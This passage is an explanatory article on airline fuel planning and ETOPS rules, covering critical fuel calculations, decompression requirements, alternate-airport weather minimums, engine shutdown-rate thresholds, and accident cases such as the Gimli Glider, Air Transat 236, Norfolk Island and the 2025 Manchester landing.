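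The airline then adds several allowances to the largest figure. It must raise the forecast wind speed by 5 percent in the unfavourable direction. If the twin faces a 40-knot headwind on its way to the alternate, the airline plans for 42 knots, and the fuel for the diversion becomes

1,200 ÷ (320 − 42) × 6.4 = 27.6 tonnes.

Most of the increase from 24 tonnes comes from the headwind, and the 5 percent allowance adds only 0.2 tonnes. An airline that doesn't use a wind model accepted by the FAA must instead add 5 percent of the fuel, about 1.4 tonnes here, which is over a tonne more than the allowance adds.

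For icing, the airline carries the greater of two amounts of fuel. The first is the fuel used by engine anti-ice, and wing anti-ice where appropriate, during the entire period of forecast icing. The second is the extra fuel burned because of ice on the airframe, plus the fuel used by anti-ice, during a tenth of that period. For example, if the forecast shows 2 hours of icing and the anti-ice systems use 0.2 tonnes an hour, the first amount is 0.4 tonnes. If ice on the airframe raised fuel burn by 20 percent, the second would be about 0.3 tonnes for 12 minutes, so the airline would carry 0.4 tonnes.

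Engines also burn more fuel as they wear. The airline must add 5 percent for this unless it has a programme to monitor how much each aircraft's fuel consumption rises. It then adds enough for 15 minutes of holding at 1,500 feet, an instrument approach and a landing. If the flight depends on the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that supplies electricity, the airline must also add the fuel that the unit burns.

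| Item | Fuel |
|---|---|
| Diversion after decompression and engine failure, with headwind | 27.6 tonnes |
| Icing | 0.4 |
| Engine deterioration | 1.4 |
| 15 minutes of holding | 1.2 |
| Approach and landing | 0.5 |
| Auxiliary power unit | 0.4 |
| Total | 31.5 tonnes |

This is the amount that must be on board at the critical point. It isn't necessarily extra fuel, since an aircraft in the middle of a flight still has the fuel it planned to use later. If the twin reaches the critical point 3.5 hours before its destination, having used none of its contingency fuel, it has

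21 + 6 + 3 + 2.4 = 32.4 tonnes.

That is just enough, but with a 5 percent contingency it would have 29.4 tonnes, and the airline would have to add 2.1. The data-based cut would therefore save only 0.9 tonnes instead of the apparent 3. On some ETOPS routes the critical fuel scenario sets the total, so cutting the contingency barely reduces it. The airline in this example would save more by also monitoring engine deterioration, which would remove 1.4 tonnes from the critical fuel.

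The critical point for fuel is where the planned fuel falls furthest short of what a diversion would need, or exceeds it by the least. This need not be the equal-time point for an engine failure. Late in a flight the aircraft has less fuel left, so a moderately long diversion there can be harder to cover than a longer one near the start.

### Four engines and a loss of pressure

For many years US rules required this fuel check only for twin-engine aircraft on ETOPS flights. Airliners with three or four engines had to carry enough oxygen for a decompression, but the rules did not require airlines to consider whether these aircraft could reach an airport at low altitude.

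To justify the 2007 rule, the FAA cited a Boeing study of a modern four-engine aircraft with normal fuel reserves. On a 16-hour route, a major decompression from about 7.25 to 12.5 hours into the flight would leave the aircraft without enough fuel to reach either its origin or its destination at 10,000 feet, so it would have to land at an airport in between. On a 10-hour route, the same was true of a decompression from 4.5 to 7.5 hours into the flight.

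A simple model shows why the gap starts before the halfway point and ends well after it. Let k be the fuel burned per mile at low altitude, relative to normal cruise, and let R be the reserves, measured in hours of cruise fuel. At hour 7.25 of the 16-hour flight, the aircraft has fuel for the remaining 8.75 hours plus R, and turning back would use 7.25k. At hour 12.5 it has 3.5 hours plus R, and continuing would use 3.5k. At each end of the gap the aircraft only just reaches an airport, so

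7.25k = 8.75 + R

3.5k = 3.5 + R.

The solution is k = 1.4 and R = 1.4 hours. The same method gives k = 1.5 and R = 1.25 hours for the 10-hour flight. Two equations will always yield two such numbers, so this does not verify Boeing's results. But the answers for the two routes are similar, and reserves of 75 to 85 minutes are plausible for ordinary planning.

Under this model, an aircraft can reach an airport at low altitude if the airport is no more than R ÷ (k − 1) hours away in normal cruise and the aircraft has enough trip fuel left to cover that distance in normal cruise. With the values above, the limit is 2.5 to 3.5 hours. On a flight of up to about 5 to 7 hours, the aircraft can therefore reach its departure or destination airport at low altitude from any point, even if there is nowhere to land on the way. Longer flights depend on en-route airports, however many engines the aircraft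 has.

The FAA cited Boeing's count of 73 decompressions, 33 of them in these larger aircraft, and several estimates of how often cabins lose pressure. Most put the rate at about one per million or one per 10 million flight hours. Airbus gave a higher rate, about 3.5 per million flight hours from faults in the pressurisation system alone, and counted nearly 3,000 events since 1959.

A decompression would occur during the 5.25-hour gap on about 1 in 54,000 flights at the Airbus rate, and about 1 in 1.9 million at the lowest rate. Both figures probably overstate the danger, because not every decompression forces the aircraft down to 10,000 feet and many long routes pass within reach of other airports. The study is more convincing as evidence of a flaw in the old rules than as an estimate of how often that flaw would endanger an aircraft.

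Section 121.646 now closes that gap. An aircraft with more than two engines that flies more than 90 minutes (with all engines running) from an adequate airport must carry enough fuel to reach one after a decompression, hold for 15 minutes and land. The FAA estimated that the 2007 rule as a whole would cost operators and US manufacturers of these aircraft $7.7 million over 16 years. It expected some operators of twin-engine aircraft to save money because the rule reduced their fuel requirements.

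### When the fuel is not there

All these calculations depend on the planned fuel being in the tanks and staying there. In its justification for the 2007 rule, the FAA described two unnamed flights where this was not the case.

The first was Air Canada Flight 143 in July 1983, a Boeing 767 flying from Montreal to Edmonton. It needed 22,300 kilograms of fuel. The fuel gauges weren't working, so ground staff measured what was in the tanks by hand and found 7,682 litres. To convert litres to kilograms they should have multiplied by about 0.8. Instead they used 1.77, the figure for pounds, which Air Canada's older aircraft still used. The calculation went

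7,682 × 1.77 = 13,597

22,300 − 13,597 = 8,703

8,703 ÷ 1.77 = 4,917 litres to add.

The correct amount to add was about 20,000 litres. The aircraft left with roughly 10,100 kilograms of fuel, less than half of what it needed, but the crew entered 22,300 kilograms into the flight computer. Both engines stopped in mid-flight. The pilots glided to a former air force base at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone survived.

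A larger contingency would not have saved the flight. The error left the aircraft with 55 percent less fuel than it needed, and a 10 percent margin calculated with the same wrong factor would have been too small as well.

In August 2001 Air Transat Flight 236, an Airbus A330 from Toronto to Lisbon, ran out of fuel over the Atlantic, although it had left with more than the rules required. After an engine change, a fuel line in the right engine had rubbed against another pipe and cracked. The crew saw that one side held less fuel than the other and opened a valve to balance them, which fed fuel from the good side into the leak. The right engine stopped first, then the left. The aircraft glided for about 19 minutes to Lajes in the Azores, and everyone survived.

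The critical fuel scenario would not have protected this flight either, because it covers increased fuel needs but not leaks. A leak can also stop both engines, and the rule covers only cases where at least one keeps running.

The FAA said that those involved had been "extremely lucky" and that both accidents could have happened in US operations. It responded by requiring an alert when the fuel available to the engines falls below what the flight needs to reach its destination. The alert has to come while the aircraft still has enough fuel to divert safely.

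The alert is well suited to a leak because it would draw the crew's attention to the total fuel rather than to an imbalance between tanks. It would less obviously have helped Flight 143, whose fuel-measuring system had failed, so the FAA's claim that the alert would prevent low fuel from causing accidents on ETOPS flights seems too strong. The agency also exempted twins with existing type certificates from the requirement for ETOPS of up to 180 minutes. The 767 and the A330, the aircraft that had prompted the rule, were both existing types, so neither had to change unless its manufacturer sought approval beyond 180 minutes.

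### The Manchester landing in 2025

On 3 October 2025 a Boeing 737-800 with 171 passengers and six crew landed at Manchester with 363 kilograms of fuel, below its final reserve of 1,101 kilograms. Malta Air was operating the flight for Ryanair from Pisa to Prestwick, near Glasgow, during Storm Amy. The shortfall was not caused by a wrong fuel load or a leak. The AAIB classed it as a serious incident, and several news outlets reported its findings in September 2026.

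To prepare for bad weather, the crew took on two tonnes of extra fuel, according to LBC's *Ryanair plane narrowly escaped disaster after landing with just three minutes left*, and chose Manchester as their alternate because the weather there was better. At Prestwick they abandoned two approaches after warnings of windshear, a sudden change in wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift. The second warning came when the aircraft was only 50 feet above the ground. Operating rules prohibited a third attempt, as Infobae's *El caso del avión de Ryanair que aterrizó en Manchester* (2026) explains.

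The pilots asked to divert to Manchester, which refused. To Thema Online's *Πανικός σε πτήση* reports that nobody gave them a reason and that it took another five minutes to get permission to go to Edinburgh. Meanwhile, they discussed declaring an emergency so they could fly to Manchester anyway, but agreed their situation did not yet justify it. The forecast for Edinburgh did not mention windshear, though the pilots knew other aircraft had abandoned landings there. They ruled out Glasgow International because its weather was similar to Prestwick's.

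The pilots also abandoned the approach to Edinburgh, at about 745 feet, after a windshear warning. The aircraft now had 2,164 kilograms of fuel. The pilots estimated that they would reach Manchester with 500 to 700 kilograms, but the flight computer predicted 300. They declared a fuel emergency and flew there.

The computer's prediction was much closer. The diversion used about 1,800 kilograms of fuel, and the aircraft landed with 63 kilograms more than the computer had predicted. Centrum.cz's *Letadlu Ryanairu po třech nezdařených přistáních téměř došlo palivo* reports that only 240 kilograms remained just before the crew shut down the engines at the stand. The AAIB thought the aircraft probably lacked the fuel for another missed approach.

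Press accounts put the remaining fuel at three to ten minutes. A week after the flight, AVweb (2025) reported about six minutes. If 1,101 kilograms lasts 30 minutes, 363 lasts about 10 and 240 about 6.5, which may explain part of the spread. An aircraft climbing away from a failed landing burns fuel much faster than one holding, so weight is a better measure than minutes. *Ryanair 737 lands with just minutes of fuel after three go-arounds* (Haynes, 2026) and *Boeing 737 lands at Manchester with just 363kg of fuel* (UK Aviation News, 2026) both report 363 kilograms.

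The refusal contributed more to the problem than any shortage in the fuel plan. Alternate fuel covers one diversion from the destination, but this aircraft flew two, with a failed approach between them. Under the procedures of the airport and its handling agent, Manchester should have accepted the flight at the first request. The AAIB could not establish why it did not, but suspected a breakdown in communication between units at the airport.

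The crew did not consider a nearer airport such as Newcastle. The investigators linked this to high workload and stress over the falling fuel, and the crew's choice of Manchester before departure may also have influenced them. Newcastle is about half as far from Edinburgh as Manchester is, so flying there would probably have saved several hundred kilograms of fuel, provided the crew could have landed in the storm. The captain judged a second approach at Edinburgh to be riskier than diverting, because another windshear warning could have left them unable to divert.

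A Boeing 787 had run into similar trouble in December 2023. The AAIB reported that its crew crossed the Atlantic, held near Manchester in high winds, and then chose to divert to East Midlands, the alternate in their plan. East Midlands turned them away because it had no capacity. They went to Birmingham, abandoned one approach because of windshear, declared a fuel emergency and landed on the second. According to the NZ Herald, the aircraft had 1.2 tonnes of fuel left, when it should have landed with at least 1.9. In both cases the crew needed the alternate because of bad weather, and the airport then refused the flight. Planners who treat the alternate as certain to be open miss this risk, because the storm that closes one airport sends many aircraft to its neighbours.

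Under international procedures, a crew declares a fuel emergency once they calculate that they will land with less than the final reserve at the nearest airport where a safe landing is possible. They can do this before using any of the reserve, and it gives them priority. In July 2022, a Qantas 737 crew approaching Perth learned that delays were much longer than published and did not have enough fuel to wait. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Fuel Mayday declaration involving Boeing 737-838, VH-VZO, abeam Wave Rock, Western Australia* (2023) reports that the crew declared an emergency, received priority and landed with the final reserve intact. Over Prestwick, the Ryanair crew still expected to land at Edinburgh with enough fuel so, as they read the rule, they had no grounds to declare the emergency that would have allowed them to divert to Manchester.

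## Which airports count as alternates, and when they are checked

US airlines check the weather and services at each alternate before departure, and check the weather again during the flight, because diversion fuel helps only if the aircraft can land when it arrives. Unlike the standard for a destination alternate, the weather standard for an ETOPS alternate drops once the flight is under way.

### Weather at an ETOPS alternate

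Every instrument approach has landing minimums, which set how low pilots may descend without seeing the runway and how much visibility they need. An airline may list an airport as an ETOPS alternate only if the forecast is good enough to leave a margin for error. The FAA's standard figures depend on the airport's equipment.

| Approaches available | Forecast ceiling | Forecast visibility |
|---|---|---|
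| One ordinary approach | Landing minimum plus 400 feet | Landing minimum plus 1 mile |
| Two approaches to different runways | Higher of the two minimums plus 200 feet | Higher of the two minimums plus half a mile |
| Category II approach | 300 feet | Three quarters of a mile |
| Category III approach | 200 feet | Half a mile |

The ceiling is the height of the lowest cloud layer that covers more than half the sky, and visibility is in statute miles. Categories II and III are for landing in very poor visibility and need special equipment and trained crews.

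At an airport with one ordinary approach, where pilots may descend to 200 feet with half a mile of visibility, the forecast must show a cloud ceiling of at least 600 feet and visibility of at least a mile and a half. If a second runway has an equally good approach, 400 feet and one mile are enough, because a broken radio aid or an unfavorable wind is less likely to rule out both approaches.

The margin allows for the weather to get worse after the airline has planned the flight, as the FAA explains in its 2008 circular. Suppose that errors in ceiling forecasts follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 300 feet. If the forecast ceiling were exactly at the landing minimum, the actual ceiling would be below it half the time. With a 200-foot margin, this would happen about 25 percent of the time, and with 400 feet about 9 percent. Real forecast errors are less regular, but the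 example shows how much a few hundred feet can reduce the risk.

The FAA's circular says wind and runway condition should also be acceptable for an aircraft landing with an engine or other systems not working.

The forecast has to be good enough from the earliest to the latest time at which the aircraft could land there. Suppose airports A and B are 2,000 nautical miles apart and a twin flies from A towards B at 480 knots in still air. It passes the ETOPS entry point, 400 nautical miles from A, at 02:00 and reaches the equal-time point, halfway between the airports, at 03:15. If it turned back at the entry point at full speed, it would land at A at 02:50. If it lost cabin pressure at the equal-time point and returned at 320 knots, it would land at 06:22. The forecast for A must therefore be good enough for a period of about three and a half hours, even though the flight would turn back to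 A only during the 75 minutes between the two points.

The window for B is much shorter. The aircraft would arrive at 05:20 at full speed, or at 06:22 after losing pressure at the equal-time point. A late departure moves both windows, so an airport that qualified under the original schedule may no longer qualify.

### Fire crews and shelter

An ETOPS alternate also needs a fire service. ICAO grades airport rescue and firefighting services by the size of aircraft they are meant to handle, and the FAA requires at least category 4 for an alternate. For ETOPS beyond 180 minutes, the aircraft must also stay within its authorised diversion time of an adequate airport with category 7 services.

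Category 4 is a modest standard, meant for aircraft up to 24 metres long. A Boeing 777-200 is about 64 metres long and would normally need category 9, for which ICAO's minimum water supply is about ten times as large. An airport whose own fire service is insufficient can still qualify if local firefighters can reinforce it within 30 minutes of being alerted and are in place when the aircraft lands.

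The low firefighting standard is a compromise. Requiring category 9 would disqualify many remote airfields and could lengthen diversions, which increases the risk from the original failure. But a diverting aircraft may already have had a fire, and a small fire crew could struggle to protect several hundred people if the landing went badly.

For ETOPS beyond 180 minutes and for polar flights, the alternate must also have facilities at or near the airport to shelter passengers from the elements and look after them. The airline must prepare a passenger recovery plan for each such alternate, covering how it will care for the passengers and get them out. An airfield with a long runway and a few dozen residents could accept a 300-seat aircraft in winter but have nowhere warm to put everyone, and the damaged aircraft might not be able to leave.

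### From dispatch to landing

Before departure, the airline must consider as an ETOPS alternate every adequate airport within its authorised diversion time that meets these standards. It uses the higher weather minimums from the table. The departure and destination airports do not have to meet those minimums unless the airline lists them as ETOPS alternates.

The next check comes before the ETOPS entry point, when the forecast for each required alternate only has to meet the operating minimums, the ordinary standard for landing. An airport whose forecast ceiling has fallen from 700 feet to 300 feet since departure can stay on the list if its approach allows landing with a ceiling as low as 200 feet.

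If an alternate fails even this test, the eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules* allow the airline to amend the release and add another. The replacement must be within the longest diversion time the FAA could authorise for that flight, which may be longer than the time the airline planned to use. Its weather forecast must be at or above operating minimums, and the flight must still meet the fuel requirements. If no airport qualifies, the flight has to change its route or turn back before the entry point.

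After the entry point, the crew does not have to turn back if the forecast worsens. The dispatcher must keep sending weather information, and the captain decides how to respond. Turning back may be no safer, because an aircraft halfway across an ocean is already about as far from land as it will get.

The lower standard at the entry point is harder to justify by forecast quality alone. In the earlier example, the aircraft might not land at A until more than four hours after passing the entry point, and a forecast that far ahead can still be badly wrong. A better justification is that applying the planning margin again would make flights turn back because of small forecast changes at airports that very few of them would ever use. The margin at dispatch is there partly to absorb those changes.

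The captain's authority covers the whole flight. An aircraft may not continue towards an airport if either the captain or the dispatcher thinks it cannot get there safely, unless the captain judges there is no safer option. Continuing then counts as an emergency, in which the captain may depart from the rules as far as safety requires.

For a normal landing, the pilots need a weather report from an approved source before they begin the final part of an instrument approach. At airports in the United States, and at foreign airports under US military control, the reported visibility must also meet the required minimum. If visibility worsens after they begin the final part, they may continue down to the minimum height and land if they can see the runway or its lights.

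### When a flight needs a destination alternate

US airlines almost always plan flights under instrument rules, which normally require them to name an alternate airport for the destination. They may leave it out if the forecast weather at the destination is good enough for at least an hour before and an hour after the expected arrival.

| | US domestic flights | US international flights |
|---|---|---|
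| Length of flight | Any | No more than 6 hours |
| Ceiling | 2,000 feet above the airport | 2,000 feet above the airport or 1,500 feet above the lowest approach minimum, whichever is higher |
| Visibility | 3 miles | 3 miles or 2 miles more than the lowest approach minimum, whichever is greater |

The international test is stricter where terrain makes the approach difficult. If pilots may descend only to 900 feet above an airport in a valley, the forecast ceiling must be at least 2,400 feet. If the aircraft has to circle to reach the runway, the ceiling must be at least 1,500 feet above the minimum for circling. Flights scheduled for more than six hours and charter flights of any length need an alternate even in perfect weather, unless none is available.

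A domestic flight needs a second alternate when the forecasts for both the destination and the first alternate are marginal. A flight also needs an alternate for the departure airport if the weather there is good enough for take-off but too poor for landing. This alternate must be within an hour's flight on one engine for a twin, and within two hours for a larger aircraft.

The FAA has loosened the weather tests for some airlines. Forecasts often mention a chance of temporarily worse conditions, which an airline would normally have to plan for. Under Exemption 3585, an airline can rely on the main forecast if the visibility in the conditional part is at least half the usual minimum at the destination and it names a second alternate to compensate for the less certain destination. Another exemption reduces the ceiling in the domestic no-alternate test from 2,000 feet to 1,000 for suitably equipped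 operations. This reduces the margin without adding another place to land, and relies on better landing equipment to compensate.

These US tests consider only the weather, so a flight in clear skies can go without an alternate even if its destination has a single runway, which an aircraft with a burst tyre could block at any time. ICAO's standard for omitting the alternate is more cautious here because it requires separate usable runways as well as reasonable certainty of landing in visual conditions.

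The weather standard for a destination alternate stays the same during the flight. An aircraft may continue to its destination only while at least one alternate in its release is forecast to be at or above the higher alternate minimums when the aircraft would arrive there. The airline can substitute another airport within fuel range. Keeping the margin makes sense because bad weather at the destination is often the reason for the diversion and may well affect the alternate too.

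### Destinations with no alternate

Some islands are so remote that no other airport is within practical reach. US airlines can fly to them on approved routes without naming an alternate, but a jet must carry enough fuel to reach the destination and then fly for at least two more hours at normal cruise consumption. Propeller aircraft must carry enough for at least three more hours. This extra fuel is often called island reserve.

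For the illustrative twin that burns 6 tonnes an hour, a two-hour island reserve is 12 tonnes. That is almost the same as the 11.4 tonnes of contingency fuel, alternate fuel and final reserve on a 10-hour flight with an ordinary alternate. But island reserve only lets the aircraft wait, which can be enough for a passing storm or a short runway closure but not for fog that stays all night.

ICAO calls a destination with no suitable alternate an isolated aerodrome. It requires jets flying to one to carry about two hours of reserve fuel. It also requires a check at the point of no return, the last point from which the aircraft can divert to another airport with its required reserves intact. The crew may continue past that point only if current weather and traffic information indicates that they will be able to land at the destination.

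Let E be the hours of fuel available after setting aside reserves, o the ground speed on the way out and h the ground speed on the way back. If the only other option is to return to the departure airport, the point of no return is at distance x, where

x ÷ o + x ÷ h = E,

which gives

x = E × o × h ÷ (o + h).

In still air, an aircraft with 6 hours of fuel and a speed of 400 knots can fly 1,200 miles out and back, and each extra hour of fuel adds 200 miles to that outbound distance. A 50-knot headwind on the way out reduces the 1,200 miles to 1,181. If the aircraft carries enough fuel to fly to its destination, attempt a landing and then divert, the crew never has to commit to landing there before seeing the weather.

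The equal-time point depends on which airport is quicker to reach and doesn't account for remaining fuel, which determines the point of no return. A crew that monitors only the equal-time point could continue towards the nearer airport without noticing that it no longer had enough fuel to reach the farther one.

### The ditching off Norfolk Island

On 18 November 2009 an air ambulance jet, an Israel Aircraft Industries Westwind, was flying a patient from Samoa to Norfolk Island in the Pacific, with six people on board. Low cloud kept the crew from landing, and they did not have enough fuel to reach another airport, so after four failed approaches they ditched in the sea at night.

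The most detailed account is *Fuel planning event, weather-related event and ditching* (2017), the second report on the accident by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). Investigators recovered the flight recorders from the seabed after an Australian Senate committee called for a new investigation and a Canadian review found that the bureau had not collected enough facts.

The captain could not get internet access at his hotel in Samoa, so he phoned a briefing office in Brisbane. The forecast for Norfolk Island was for visibility of at least 10 kilometres and scattered cloud at 2,000 feet. Australian rules required an alternate, or fuel to wait for better weather, only if the forecast was below the airport's alternate minimums of a 1,269-foot ceiling and 6 kilometres' visibility. The flight therefore did not need an alternate.

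The captain left with about 7,200 pounds of fuel, although the aircraft could carry 8,700 and the operator's other pilots said they normally filled the tanks for such flights. He later cited the price of fuel at remote airports and the cost of carrying extra weight, among other reasons. The fuel load did not meet a separate requirement to allow for aircraft system failures. He had also not obtained the forecast winds, and the headwinds were stronger than he expected.

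The weather at Norfolk Island worsened during the flight, but only some of the reports reached the crew. The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time, 11.5 hours behind the island's local time.

| Time | Event | Did the crew receive the report? |
|---|---|---|
| 07:39 | Report of overcast cloud at 1,100 feet | No |
| 08:00 | Another report of overcast cloud at 1,100 feet | Yes, at 08:02 |
| 08:03 | New forecast of broken cloud at 1,000 feet | No |
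| 08:30 | Report of broken cloud at 300 feet | No |
| 08:44 | Point of no return for Nouméa, New Caledonia | |
| 09:00 | Point of no return for Nadi, Fiji | |
| 09:02 | Report of scattered cloud at 500 feet and broken cloud at 1,100 | Yes, at 09:05 |
| 09:28 | Broken cloud at 300 feet | Yes, directly from the island |

The landing minimum for the planned approach was 484 feet, so a landing still looked possible from both reports the crew received before 09:28. They never received the 08:30 report, which showed that it was not. The ATSB later worked out the points of no return. If the 08:30 report had arrived promptly, the crew would have had around 14 minutes to choose Nouméa and half an hour to choose Nadi.

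Missing information was only part of the problem. The report received at 08:02 put the cloud below the alternate minimums. A forecast of cloud that low before departure would have required an alternate. The captain did not ask for another report until 09:04, after both points had passed. He later told investigators that he had been estimating the point of no return but could not recall where it was, and the ATSB found his method unsuitable. The previous night, the island's automatic weather station had reported more cloud than the aircraft met on its approach, and the captain expected the same again.

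After the first failed approach, the aircraft had about 1,040 pounds of fuel left and was 432 nautical miles from Nouméa. The captain had chosen not to load another 1,500 pounds, which would have lasted almost 70 minutes at cruise consumption, not counting the extra fuel burned to carry it. With full tanks, the crew could probably have reached Nouméa from there, though perhaps without full reserves.

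The first officer and the flight nurse were seriously injured, but everyone got out of the sinking aircraft. They had three life jackets between them and no life raft. A boat rescued them 85 minutes later, after a firefighter happened to see the captain's torch.

In 2014 Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority required all passenger-carrying transport flights to the country's remote islands to leave with enough fuel to reach an alternate. Previously, only charter flights had explicit fuel requirements for these islands. The new requirement addresses the old system's greatest weakness, its dependence on a crew getting the right weather report by long-distance radio before a deadline they might have miscalculated. Regulators classed air ambulance flights as "aerial work", which had lower standards. When the Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported in 2017, the authority had proposed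 to reclassify these flights but had not yet done so.

### Two airliners in fog at Mildura

A forecast can fail even when the destination is not remote. On 18 June 2013 two Boeing 737s, one flown by Virgin Australia from Brisbane and one by Qantas from Sydney, were flying to Adelaide when fog developed there. Both diverted to Mildura, where they landed in conditions below the landing minimums. The ATSB's *Landing below minima due to fog involving Boeing 737s, VH-YIR and VH-VYK* (2016) found that both aircraft had left with enough fuel to meet the rules and their airlines' policies, given the original forecasts.

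The Virgin aircraft carried about 940 kilograms of fuel beyond its trip fuel and reserves, and the Qantas aircraft carried 1,300. According to the ATSB's timeline, forecasters added a 30 percent chance of fog at 07:00, after the Virgin flight had departed but 27 minutes before the Qantas flight took off. This conflicts with the ATSB's statement that fog was not in the forecast when the two aircraft departed, although the Qantas crew may have finished their planning by 07:00.

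At 08:00 a new forecast predicted that the fog would clear by 09:00. The Qantas crew knew this and had enough fuel to wait about 45 minutes. The Virgin crew did not learn of the fog until 08:44, because their airline's ground staff expected it to clear and did not pass on the change. When the fog persisted, the Virgin crew diverted at 09:04 and the Qantas crew at 09:13.

Mildura looked like a reasonable choice because current reports put its weather above the alternate minimums, although the forecast mentioned temporary low cloud. Both crews considered an automatic landing at Adelaide but preferred Mildura, where the weather appeared much better. According to AeroInside's *Qantas B738 at Mildura on Jun 18th 2013, landed below weather minima*, the Qantas crew checked several diversion airports and found fog reported at all but one.

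The weather at Mildura then deteriorated too. At 09:16 a departing air ambulance pilot warned of low cloud, but neither airliner was on that radio frequency. Two minutes later a weather report showed cloud at 200 feet, but the approach required aircraft to be clear of cloud by the time they descended to 393 feet, at the lowest. The airport's automatic weather broadcast was out of service, and the air traffic control system did not automatically show such reports to the controller. When the controller read out a later report at 09:36, both crews were talking on another frequency.

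The Qantas crew descended 200 feet below the published minimum, saw the runway and landed at 09:46 with their reserves intact. AVweb's *ATSB: 737 Lands With 1,179 Lbs. Fuel Remaining* reports that the Virgin crew had let them go first, mistakenly believing the Qantas aircraft had less fuel. The Virgin crew gave up their first approach at 132 feet above the ground, told the passengers to brace, and landed in fog on the second at 10:14. They had 1,179 pounds (about 535 kilograms) of fuel left, enough for 15 minutes of flight.

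An ordinary destination alternate might not have solved this problem, because even if the airlines had named Mildura and carried the fuel to get there, both aircraft could still have arrived to find fog. A second alternate in a different weather system, or enough fuel to leave Mildura after one failed approach, would have been more useful. The ATSB noted that fog is rare and hard to forecast reliably at certain locations, so an airline may have little past experience of it there.

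The changes that followed mostly concerned information. Virgin revised its flight planning and monitoring, the weather bureau improved its forecasting equipment, and the ATSB recommended restoring alerts about sudden changes at airports with automatic broadcasts. The ATSB's list of safety actions included no new legal minimum for alternate fuel on flights like these. Better warnings would have helped both crews, but only while they still had enough fuel to act on them.

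A similar problem occurred in Western Australia in November 2021. Travel Weekly's *Flight crew had lost confidence in their flight plan* describes how a Fokker 100 flying from Perth to Paraburdoo met bad weather that had not been forecast. After two failed approaches, the crew no longer trusted the forecasts and were reluctant to divert. After a third failed, their fuel was close to the final reserve, so they had to continue below the minimum height to land. A crew has good reason to doubt other forecasts after one has proved wrong, but staying uses up the fuel they need to divert.

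### When a remote airport closes

An airline can decide to load more fuel or inspect an engine more often, but it usually doesn't own its alternates. According to the FAA's circular, remote airports close or cut services because of political and funding priorities. For example, the US Navy closed its air station at Adak in 1997, and the State of Alaska took over the airport and kept it open. A military base maintains runways, fire crews and fuel supplies for its own purposes, and airlines benefit without having to pay for them all year, but a small community has less reason to provide as much.

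One closure can change what a route requires. Suppose that two large airports are 2,900 nautical miles apart, with a small airfield halfway between them. At a one-engine speed of 400 knots, an aircraft flying directly over all three is never more than 109 minutes from an airport, so 120-minute approval is enough. Without the middle airfield, the longest diversion becomes

1,450 ÷ 400 = 3.63 hours, or about 218 minutes.

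That exceeds both the 180- and 207-minute limits, even though the aircraft, its engines and the airline's maintenance are the same as before.

An airport that stays open but loses its fire service, and has no local crew to call on, can still count as adequate but not as an ETOPS alternate. The airline also can't list an airport as an alternate if it has no weather forecasts or reports, or if nobody checks the state of the runway.

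An airline has little reason to pay for an airport that it may use once in several years, especially when its competitors would benefit just as much. Public money can pay for such airports instead. The FAA helps fund the airfield at Midway Atoll, a former naval base in the Pacific that is now a wildlife refuge, so that aircraft can land there in an emergency.

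## How engine reliability sets the permitted diversion time

When a remote airfield closes and diversions on a route become longer, the airline may need an aircraft approved for a longer diversion time. For a twin-engine aircraft, that approval depends largely on how rarely its engines shut down in flight. Regulators measure this with the in-flight shutdown (IFSD) rate, the number of shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours over the past 12 months.

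A twin that flies for one hour adds two engine-hours. In an example from the FAA, 100 twins flying 10 hours a day accumulate 730,000 engine-hours a year, so seven shutdowns would give a rate of

7 ÷ 730 = 0.0096 per 1,000 engine-hours.

The in-flight shutdown rate covers the most recent 12 months and is updated monthly. The FAA calculates it for each combination of airframe and engine across the world fleet, including aircraft that never fly an ETOPS route. Boeing asked to count only hours in flight, but the FAA kept engine-hours because the industry already tracked them when ETOPS began. Engine-hours include time running on the ground, which adds no in-flight shutdowns, so the rate slightly understates shutdowns per hour of flight.

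### What counts as a shutdown

A shutdown counts whatever its cause, including a broken part, ice or a crew's precaution. It counts even if a pilot briefly cycles the engine's start control and the engine then runs normally. An event does not count as a shutdown if the engine goes out and relights automatically, or if it keeps running but fails to deliver the thrust the crew want.

The crew of Flight 842 throttled their failing engine back to idle and later shut it down, so the event counted toward the in-flight shutdown rate. It would not have counted if they had left the engine idling all the way to Hawaii, even though the aircraft would have had hardly more thrust than with the engine shut down. Manufacturers applying for approval must still report such cases to the FAA, so the engineers who assess the engine see them.

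The 2010 revision of the European guidance, EASA's *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Aeroplanes ETOPS Certification and Operation* (AMC 20-6), counts engine shutdowns from take-off decision speed, above which pilots normally continue the take-off even if an engine fails. The FAA starts counting slightly later, when the aircraft leaves the ground.

### The thresholds

The FAA's limits for type design approval are in Appendix K to Part 25, its regulations on the design of large aircraft. CustomsMobile's *Appendix K to Part 25* reproduces the text as of September 2026.

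| Longest diversion | Highest IFSD rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Engine-hours per shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 20,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 50,000 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 100,000 |

The piston engines of 1952 failed once every 4,000 hours, a rate of 0.25 per 1,000 engine hours. At a rate of 0.01, a twin-engine aircraft would have two engine shutdowns in 100,000 flight hours, the FAA's figure for the whole life of a typical airliner.

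The world fleet must normally have at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA assesses it. The agency can accept fewer if, for example, the same engine has a good record on another aircraft. Manufacturers can also earn approval through testing. The FAA may also approve a shutdown rate slightly above the limit, because one shutdown can distort the rate for a small fleet.

For the 120-minute limit, if the shutdown rate is between 0.02 and 0.05, the manufacturer must list corrective actions that would bring it down to 0.02, and airlines must carry them out to use the aircraft for ETOPS. The manufacturer must also find an effective fix for each shutdown or loss of thrust, unless it cannot identify the cause or no fix is technically feasible. It no longer has to find these fixes once the rate is at or below 0.02, or 0.01 for diversions beyond 180 minutes.

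### From a shutdown rate to a risk

The calculation for piston twins also works for jets. Let r be the shutdown rate per engine-hour and t the diversion time in hours. The risk of losing both engines, per flight hour, is about

2 × r² × t.

| Rate per 1,000 hours | Diversion | Double failures per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 hours | 2 × 0.00005² × 2 = 1 in 100 million |
| 0.02 | 3 hours | 2 × 0.00002² × 3 = 2.4 in a billion |
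| 0.01 | 5.5 hours | 2 × 0.00001² × 5.5 = 1.1 in a billion |

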